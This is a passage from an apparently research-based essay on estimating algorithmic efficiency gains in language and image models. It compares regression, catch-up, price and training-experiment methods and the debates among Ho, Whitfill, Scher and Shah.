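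On this measure, 60% to 95% of the gains came from larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% from algorithms. The range is the spread across 12 pairs of models, not a confidence interval. Algorithms account for about 41% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, a later type of recurrent network, but only about 5% of the gain from an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. The conference paper adds that its shares come from point estimates and are only illustrative.

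The share due to algorithms is smaller in later pairs because developers were scaling up faster. The equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the smaller share is not evidence that innovation slowed down.

The share of progress credited to algorithms also depends on the unit of measurement. Algorithms account for 19% of the fall in perplexity between the 2012 network and GPT-3. But by the study's totals for 2014 to 2023, algorithms multiplied effective compute by 22,000 and growth in compute multiplied it by a million. Those factors are 4.3 and 6 orders of magnitude, so algorithms contributed about 42% of the growth in effective compute.

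### The same method for image models

The method came from an earlier study of image classifiers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) extended a dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its equation predicts accuracy from effective compute and effective data, each with its own date term. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement, depending on which two models are compared.

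The similarity to the language result is encouraging, but the two studies share a design and therefore its weaknesses. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few models to estimate the effect of data scaling from their sample alone, so they used prior distributions that pulled the coefficients towards zero. They would have preferred to estimate a separate efficiency level for each year, but the data were too sparse, particularly for the early years. They therefore assumed a constant rate of progress and warned readers not to conclude that progress had been steady.

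### Whitfill's objection

Both regressions treat the quality of methods as a function of the date alone. Whitfill's 2025 note drops this assumption by giving each model its own deviation from the trend, ε:

D_eff = D × e^(β′ × (Y − Y₀) + ε)

To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill ignores the irreducible loss and the parameter term. Taking logarithms then gives

ln(L) = ln(B) − β × ln(D) − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

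A researcher can observe D and Y but not ε. If ε were unrelated to the size of the training run, leaving it out would only add noise. But laboratories choose how much to train after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments, so ε and the size of the run are probably related.

The regression understates algorithmic progress if the correlation is positive, for example because companies with the largest datasets also have the best data engineering. It overstates progress if the correlation is negative, for example because a company with far better methods can lead with a modest training run.

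Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the language study, and set the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and ln(D) was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The claim that progress might be nine times slower comes from a separate comparison. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is β_year / β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides it by about nine. This is a logarithmic growth rate, so a halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years, and an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year would become 1.1×.

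Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and selection probably cannot explain the whole gap. In his simplified equation, the regression still estimates the total yearly improvement correctly, so if it lowers β from 0.37 to 0.04, it must raise the date coefficient by 0.33 times the yearly growth in ln(D). But the fitted date coefficient is only 0.036. If datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, the true β_year would have to be negative, meaning that methods were getting worse. Datasets very probably grew faster than that, since training compute was doubling roughly every six months in this period.

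The two values of β also measure different things. The experimental β is the rate at which the data term shrinks after subtracting the irreducible loss. The preferred regression sets the irreducible loss to zero, so its β describes the total loss. If the irreducible loss is 1.7 and the data term is 0.3, an exponent of 0.37 on the data term becomes 0.37 × 0.3 / 2.0, or about 0.06, when measured on the total. The date coefficient shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio β_year / β hardly changes.

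Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight, because adding an irreducible loss to the regression barely changed the exponents. But that regression estimated the irreducible loss on WikiText at about zero, so it was a weak test. They thought it more likely that their models covered the wrong range of compute. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

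Ho accepted the objection in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still argued that efficiency probably grows severalfold each year, because different methods and case studies all point to fast progress. His best guess was about 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of the estimates Ho lists use observational data on released models, and Whitfill's argument applies to nearly all such estimates. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is less vulnerable to this argument, because both models and the slope between them come from one company. Whitfill suggests using experiments or variation in compute that is unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's methods. A chip shortage that hit some developers at random would create such variation.

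### Adding the developer to the regression

Another partial remedy is to give each developer its own constant, as Mertens and colleagues do for ten major companies and three groups of smaller developers. Their regression predicts the log-odds of an MMLU-Pro score from log compute, the developer and one of three release periods. The period coefficients measure progress shared by all developers, and dividing a coefficient by the effect of compute converts it into an efficiency gain.

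Shared progress between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, was 7.5×, or roughly 3.5× a year. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as the baseline group of small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Whitfill was therefore right that laboratories differ greatly at a given date, but shared progress remained within the range of earlier estimates after the regression allowed for those differences.

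However, that result is fragile. Nearly all of the shared gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among the 122 models from major developers, the coefficient for the last period is not significantly different from zero and implies a gain of only 2.2×.

Developer constants also remove only lasting differences between developers. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If developers choose the size of each run according to how good its recipe is, Whitfill's bias remains.

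Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which their data put at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, an outside estimate that is nearly 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. They calculate that the extra compute alone, without any progress in methods, should have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. They account for the difference with a large negative term specific to GPT-4.5, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same pattern. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from the same source, scale was still the largest factor at the frontier.

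### What the date coefficient measures

A date coefficient measures the average yearly improvement among models with equal compute, whatever the cause. In the language study, a year of progress lowered perplexity by about 10%. Changes in training data or testing can have effects several times as large. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That drop equals more than three years of progress at the estimated rate, and part of it comes from training on text that resembles the test. Ho and colleagues argue that such changes mostly add noise, because they happened once or irregularly and did not accumulate every year.

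The coefficient cannot show when progress happened or which innovations caused it. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff gave a pronounced difference, and they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. To estimate the contribution of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, they had to add a separate variable for it. In the preprint, they estimated the transformer's efficiency gain at 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×.

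Estimating the effect of compute separately removes the need to distinguish it from the effect of time within one regression. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this with METR's time horizons. It divides the growth rate of the time horizon by an estimate of how strongly the horizon responds to compute, then subtracts the growth rate of compute. The remainder is an efficiency gain of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. This figure includes gains from post-training, which the language study left out. The interval is no narrower than those from the regressions.

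These calculations can't show that the passage of time produced the gains. If some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, efficiency will appear to rise each year because the runs are growing, even if nobody invents anything new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this may explain most of the measured progress. In that case, a year without growth in training compute would bring much less algorithmic progress than the date coefficient predicts.

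## Comparisons that hold the training recipe or the score fixed

A regression on released models struggles to separate compute from release date because the two have risen together. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing models that share a training recipe or a score. When the recipe is the same, they can estimate the within-family slope k from differences in compute, without a date term. When the score is the same, they don't need a slope, because they can track the least compute used to reach that score over time. Estimates that fix the recipe centre on an efficiency gain of about 6× a year, while estimates that fix the score centre on 10× to 60× a year. Part of the gap is noise, but the two comparisons also measure different things.

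### A capability scale built without dates or compute

The main study that fixes the recipe is the Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025. Ho and colleagues first needed a capability score for every model. They took 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection, which combines its own tests with results from elsewhere, and they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then assumed that each result follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

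predicted result = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × (S − D)))

S is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and λ is the benchmark's steepness. A high λ means the tasks are about equally hard, so results climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

These equations have no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 1 to every S and D, or if you double every S and D and halve every λ. The researchers therefore set one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For that benchmark, the curve predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 (S = 1.60) and 93% for GPT-5 (S = 2.65). On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a steepness of 3, the same two models would get 18% and 84%.

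Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a result, but the scores are fairly stable. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median growth in scores was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the frontier in the main analysis. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any relationship between the scores and compute comes from the data.

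### Taking the slope from one recipe

The estimate of algorithmic progress then takes two steps. The first is to measure the slope of capability against ln(C) within each family of models that share a recipe. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families from Meta, with four models each, and averaged the three slopes to get k. The second is to calculate b = S − k × ln(C) for every model with a compute estimate, and measure how much b rises per year among the models that set capability records. Dividing that rise by k and taking the exponential gives the yearly efficiency gain.

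This analysis leaves out distilled models because the compute of their final training run doesn't include the compute spent on the larger model that helped train them. The table shows the results with each family's slope and with the average slope.

| Source of the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year, capability records | Efficiency gain per year, records for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
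| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× (1× to 50×) | 9× (3× to 40×) |

All three slopes are below the 0.22 that the same researchers got from a pooled fit, as the omitted-variable argument predicts.

The ranges in the last row run from the lowest limit for any family to the highest. The ranges for single families are 95% intervals that reflect only noise in the trend of b over time. They treat k as known, although it comes from four models, so even the range of 1× to 50× leaves out some of the uncertainty.

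The central figure also depends on whether one averages the slopes before or after converting them to efficiency gains. Averaging first gives 6×. Converting first gives gains of 5×, 4× and 20×, which have a geometric mean of about 7× and an arithmetic mean of nearly 10×.

When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back in, they gained a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. The central estimate fell only slightly, to around 5× a year.

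### Why a smaller slope means faster progress

The slope affects the estimate in two ways. If extra compute raises capability only a little, growth in compute explains less of the improvement at the frontier, so better methods must explain more. Each unit of improvement from better methods is also equivalent to more compute, because a developer using the old methods would have needed a larger increase in compute to match it.

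The steady frontier from the earlier worked example shows both effects. Scores there rise by 0.55 units a year and ln(C) rises by 1.50, so better methods contribute m = 0.55 − 1.50 × k. The efficiency gain G satisfies

ln(G) = m / k = 0.55 / k − 1.50

or, in terms of factors,

G = e^(0.55/k) / 4.5

The numerator is how much compute would have had to grow to produce a year's improvement with unchanged methods. Compute actually grew about 4.5×, and better methods have to account for the rest.

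| k | Growth in compute needed with unchanged methods | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16× | 3.5× |
| 0.18 | 21× | 4.7× |
| 0.168 | 26× | 5.9× |
| 0.12 | 98× | 22× |

This simple formula comes close to the published figures for all three families. Dividing by a smaller slope explains only part of the increase from 3.5× to 22×. With m held at 0.25 units, reducing k from 0.20 to 0.12 would raise the gain to 8×, and the rest of the increase comes from the larger m.

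An error in k also changes the estimated gain more when k is small. Lowering k from 0.20 to 0.19 raises the gain by 16%, while lowering it from 0.12 to 0.11 raises the gain by about 50%. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 had such a shallow slope. As far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models in that family, so they kept the family in the average but trusted it less.

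### Whether one slope fits every recipe

Using one k for all models assumes that a better recipe shifts the line without tilting it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, uses a looser assumption. Its authors reduced the results of many public models on many benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability. Within a family, these measures rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but families convert compute into capability at different rates:

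S = k_f × ln(C) + b_f

The subscript f means that each family has its own slope and constant. This lets researchers combine families in one analysis without assuming that the same amount of compute yields the same capability in each.

The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares the HellaSwag benchmark scores of three model families, Gopher (2021), Cerebras-GPT (2023) and Pythia (2023), each trained with a fixed recipe. It reports that the compute needed for the same score differed by more than 10× between families, and says that none of the three used distillation or training data chosen to resemble benchmarks.

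If an old recipe has a k of 0.168 and a new one has 0.20, for example, the efficiency gain grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could work this way, but they had too few frontier models at widely different scales to test it. The newest of their three model families has the shallowest slope, which is the opposite of what we would expect if newer recipes benefited more from scale. With only four models per family, this is weak evidence either way.

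Developers can also scale up the same recipe in different ways. Meta trained every Llama 2 model on about 2 trillion tokens, so the larger ones used more compute only because they had more parameters. A small model trained on that much text has too few parameters for its data, so adding parameters alone helps more than using the same compute to increase parameters and data in balance. This makes k steeper than it would be under balanced scaling, and the estimated efficiency gain too low.

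### Following the least compute that reaches a score

Fixing the score removes the need to estimate m or k. The researcher picks a score, finds the first model to reach it, and then records each later model that reaches it with less compute than any before. The slope of log compute against date across these models gives the catch-up rate. This rate would equal the efficiency gain, e^(m/k), if every laboratory used the best available methods and trained models of every size.

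Ho and colleagues tried this as a check on their main result. Few models have exactly the same score, so they grouped models into bands 0.3 units wide. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute requirement fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of around 10×. Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 changed the estimate from 300× to 10×. The bands are also fairly wide, since with a k of 0.168, getting from the bottom to the top with the same methods takes 6 times more compute. The researchers considered this approach less reliable and put it in an appendix.

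*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the appendix analysis its main method. Scher objected that the original main analysis took its slope from only 12 models, fewer than the appendix analysis used. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each score threshold, he counted every model at or above it, rather than only those within a band.

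| Score to reach | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
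| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median slope is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, weighting each threshold by how informative he judged it to be and giving the last three no weight. This came to 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

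The weighted mean depends heavily on the implausible line for the threshold of 45. Without that line, the same weights give about 25×. xAI's Grok 3, which had an unusually large training run, was the first model in the dataset to reach 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but Scher points out that training methods didn't improve that much in a week.

The lower thresholds have a different problem. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, was the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lacked either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3 in November 2022 but had no compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with a much larger model than necessary, which makes the later fall look steeper.

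### Objections and reruns

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, responded to the analysis in detail. His first objection was that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, since many people believe their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. With only Grok 3 removed, the threshold of 45 still showed a fall of more than 3,000× a year. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he noted that removing two models had changed the weighted mean a good deal.

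Scher also varied which compute estimates were included, based on their quality. With only the most confident estimates, the median was 13× and the weighted mean 47×. With every available estimate, the weighted mean was 55× but the median rose to 70×, and one threshold showed required compute falling by a factor of more than 10^16 a year. An early version of the analysis produced rates such as 200× because a couple of models had wrong compute figures in the database. The method is sensitive to such errors because it uses the lowest compute figure at each score, so an estimate that is ten times too low sets a record, while an equally large overestimate usually has no effect.

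Shah also objects that developers may have tuned newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that test questions may have leaked into later training data. Either would raise scores without a matching rise in general ability. Shah adds that newer models are more likely to reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use.

Scher's own check of the result illustrates that swap. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, which came out 7.5 months earlier. The newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with 8.6 × 10^24 for the older one, an 11-fold reduction equivalent to about 46× a year. But it produced about 60 million output tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimated that running it through the index cost about $38, roughly 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

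Scher considers this acceptable, because running a model usually costs little compared with what a serious misuser could afford. Shah replied that the running cost does matter for tasks at the edge of what models can usefully do. They agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate, allowing for the weaknesses of the method, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

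### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Based on their views, Scher and Shah each predicted the smallest amount of compute that would be needed to train any model scoring 65 a year later.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
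| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13× |

Nobody can settle the forecast as written, because the index changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in January 2026, dropping three benchmarks and adding harder ones. VentureBeat reported that top scores fell from 73 to 50. In August 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis listed was 63, so no listed model reached 65. The company removed a benchmark that models had saturated on 4 September and changed the benchmarks again before the end of the month.

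Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small Alibaba model from 2026, illustrates the size of the change. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, a page by the model-hosting company Doubleword, listed it at 43 on version 4.0, and a later edition of the page lists it at 18.2 on version 4.3.

The same model allows a rough check of the forecast. If all scores had shrunk in proportion to the top ones, 65.9 on the old index would have become about 45, slightly above this model's 43. Alibaba Cloud says the model uses 3 billion parameters per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens would have taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches Shah's central forecast. If Alibaba used as much compute as Scher estimated for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total would be nearer 8 × 10^23. Either figure lies within both intervals. However, changing the benchmarks did not shrink all scores equally, so the check shows only that a fall of roughly 5× to 13× is plausible.

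### Equal compute and falling prices

Researchers can also fix compute and compare scores, as Epoch AI did with GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b to get its estimate of 2× to 5× a year.

An independent calculation gives a similar range. In a regression by Mertens and colleagues that controls for developer and release period, ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of an MMLU-Pro score. If that slope also holds for MMLU, gpt-oss-20b's best official score of 85.3% implies an efficiency gain of about 1,400× over GPT-3, or 4× a year. The outside evaluation's score of 69% implies only 65×, or 2.2× a year. The choice of test result alone can move the estimate across most of Epoch AI's range. The comparison also counts the benefit of reasoning at length, and of any distillation or benchmark preparation, as an efficiency gain.

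Ho and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across many models. They took models that had been at the capability frontier and looked for later models trained with similar compute, within a factor of about 1.4. Scores rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year depending on the amount of compute, with a median of around 0.4. With a k of 0.168, that median corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 11× a year, close to the median from their fixed-score bands.

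Broader data show less change over time on some tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, the researchers estimated a score that only a small share of models exceeded. They fitted this limit to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of the six tasks, the share of later models below the limit was within two percentage points of the expected figure. In mathematics, the limit kept rising.

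This suggests that scores at fixed compute improve much faster for some skills than for others. It doesn't rule out fast progress among the best models, because the test counts how many models cross the limit, not how far they exceed it. A few exceptionally efficient models would hardly change the result, even though a catch-up rate depends on them.

Prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run benchmarks on current and past models, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall came from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. To account for both, they restricted the data to open models, which many companies can host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year for better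 algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the hardware component as about 1.3× a year and the algorithmic component as 3.22× (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It adds that the rate depends strongly on the score chosen.

Counting all the tokens a model generates is essential here, because the price per token leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use to get their answers. When Scher used the price per token, the median fall was 37× a year and his weighted mean was 82×.

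The 3× price estimate matches the 2024 regression on pretraining, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The cost of running a model depends on how many parameters it uses per token and how many tokens it generates. A developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model on more text, which doesn't necessarily save training compute. The price estimate is therefore better evidence that efficiency is improving several-fold a year than of how fast training requirements are falling.

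### Why catch-up can outpace the frontier

Catch-up concerns a score that some model has already reached, while progress at the frontier concerns the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a model at today's largest scale with last year's methods. Laboratories have little reason to do that, so researchers infer frontier progress from a slope.

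If Scher's figures were frontier rates, they would conflict with the Rosetta Stone results. With a k of 0.168, an efficiency gain of 60× a year would raise scores by 0.69 units, more than the frontier's yearly growth of 0.55, even before counting the growth in compute. A gain of 16× would add 0.47 units, leaving 0.08 for compute, which should have contributed about 0.25. With a k of 0.12, a gain of 16× could fit the results, but 60× would still be too large.

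One reason for the difference is that the first model to reach a score may have relied on a large budget and ordinary methods. The next model on the line then needs less compute partly because its laboratory already had better methods and partly because of new ideas. GPT-5's advantage over Grok 4 in methods was worth about 0.41 units, or roughly 11× in compute. If a catch-up line starts with a model that far behind the best methods, and methods improve by 0.297 units a year, the compute requirement falls by about 67× in the first year. The same gap adds much less when averaged over five years, giving a fall of about 9.5× a year, but most of Scher's lines cover a year or less.

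A catch-up line also falls as more models come out, even if the average recipe stays the same. Suppose efficiency varies at random, on a bell curve in log compute, with the 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles that Mertens and colleagues found within single developers. The most efficient of 50 models would then need, on average, about a fifth as much compute as the most efficient of five.

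Scher notes that followers also have an easier task. They know the capability is achievable, they may be able to copy published methods, and they can train on outputs from the model they are trying to match.

Other factors work in the opposite direction. A catch-up line can fall only when somebody trains a small, efficient model and its compute is public. For this reason, Shah expected the lack of compute estimates for closed models to bias measured catch-up downwards. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that efficiency gains so far have favoured large training runs. If so, the newest methods help less at the smaller scales where catch-up happens than at the frontier.

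Catch-up was far faster in Mertens and colleagues' data, where the compute needed for some modest MMLU-Pro scores fell by up to 8,000× between October 2022 and March 2025, or about 40× a year if the fall took the whole period. Progress shared by all developers came to only 7.5× over roughly the same time. Multiplying that by the largest gap between developers, 61×, gives about 460×, so differences between individual models must account for the remaining factor of 17 or more. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising by 3× to 18× a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

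A developer with a tenth of the compute could match today's best model in about 25 months if the catch-up rate is 3× a year, 10 months at 16× and 7 months at 60×. The frontier rate instead measures how much a leading laboratory would gain next year without any more compute. The Llama slopes imply a gain of about 0.3 units, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

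## Training experiments that compare old and new methods directly

In a training experiment, researchers choose which models to train instead of relying on those that developers have released. They can train an old method and a new one on the same data over the same range of compute, so compute no longer rises with date and differences between laboratories don't affect the comparison. They can also measure how each method's performance changes with compute, rather than assume that the two curves are parallel. The main drawback is cost, since academic researchers can usually afford only small runs. They are also limited to methods that developers have published.

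### Retraining image classifiers to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known image classifiers from scratch until each matched AlexNet by including the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, equivalent to halving every 16 months, or falling by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

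GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet but 2.6 times more operations per pass, so it used 4.3 times less training compute overall. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

The result depends on training details. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. This change often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4, with little effect on their final accuracy. AlexNet had also almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

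Measuring against a fixed old target may understate progress at the frontier. Starting from AlexNet leaves out the compute that AlexNet itself saved over scaling up earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown suggest that such first-time achievements could represent gains of 100× or more. Newer networks also aim for higher accuracy than AlexNet's. VGG-11 reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute to match any accuracy AlexNet could reach, so it counts as no progress on this measure.

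The choice of target made little difference in the one check reported. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, fell by a factor of 10 in about four years, halving every 17 months. But by 2019, both targets took little compute to reach. If a new method saves more compute in larger runs, tests at an old level of performance will miss part of its benefit.

### Ablations explain only a small part of the gain

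*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looks for this effect in language models, starting from the 22,000× efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from published models. If that gain came from many separate improvements, researchers should be able to find them by ablation, which means reverting one feature of a modern model, retraining it, and measuring how much more compute it needs.

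Most of the changes were worth less than 1.5× each, and only a handful approached or exceeded 2×. Their gains also overlapped. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which discusses the first version of the paper, the changes made to the transformer since 2017 would have given 3.5× if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they gave only 1.3×.

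The total was 7.9× in small runs, even including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them. For some innovations they did not test, the researchers used estimates from the literature: about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

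### Scaling up LSTMs and transformers

The researchers then tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained three kinds of model at several sizes: a modern transformer, an early-style transformer without the main changes made since 2017, and an LSTM. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same web text dataset, using about 40 tokens per parameter.

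To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned the LSTM's learning rate as thoroughly as the transformers'. They used one layer because it did better than two, and they left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In a small test, this lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

For each kind of model, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute:

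loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

A larger exponent α means that extra compute helps more.

| Model | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from 10× more compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two transformers' curves are nearly parallel, but the LSTM's is clearly shallower. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

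### Extrapolating the gain

If two methods follow power laws with different exponents, the efficiency gain is itself a power of compute:

G(F) = constant × F^(α_new / α_old − 1)

F is the compute used by the newer method. The modern transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3 and about 3 × 10^16 to reach 4.4. Between these losses, the gain rises from 7.9× to 29× while compute rises 30-fold, which gives an exponent of ln(29/7.9) / ln(30), or about 0.38. The fitted values of α give a similar exponent of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39.

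The first version of the paper reported gains of 6.3× and 26× at these two points, which imply an exponent of 0.42. The next table extends both versions to larger runs, along with a calculation that uses the early-style transformer's α of 0.089.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | First version (exponent 0.42) | Revised gaps (0.38) | Early-style slope (0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3× | 7.9× | 7.9× |
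| 3 × 10^16 | 26× | 29× | 24× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 6,000× | 4,000× | 1,700× |
| 10^23 | 14,000× | 9,000× | 3,300× |

The revised paper extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its estimate of a typical budget for notable models in 2023. It gives three factors at that budget: 352× for replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7× for a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6× for gains that don't depend on scale. The 2.6× seems to combine 2× for mixture of experts with 1.3× for later changes to the transformer. Without mixture of experts, the product of the three factors is about 1,700×, the same as in the last column. The 4,000× figure is higher because it uses the modern transformer's slope, whereas the paper seems to use the early-style transformer's slope and treat later changes as a constant 1.3×.

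The two transformer exponents differ by only 0.004, but the predicted gains differ almost threefold at 10^23 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so 1.3 × 10^22 is roughly 65,000 times the largest scale tested and 10^23 is about 500,000 times. The fit also used only results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, a range of little more than a factor of 20.

The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the transformer's. Another group's experiments with the same tokenizer gave transformer exponents of 0.092 to 0.106, in line with the 0.093 in this study. But the researchers found very little work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between the two. They note that SGD, a simple training algorithm, seemed much worse than Adam for transformers until other researchers found settings that made it almost as good.

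### A better balance between model size and data

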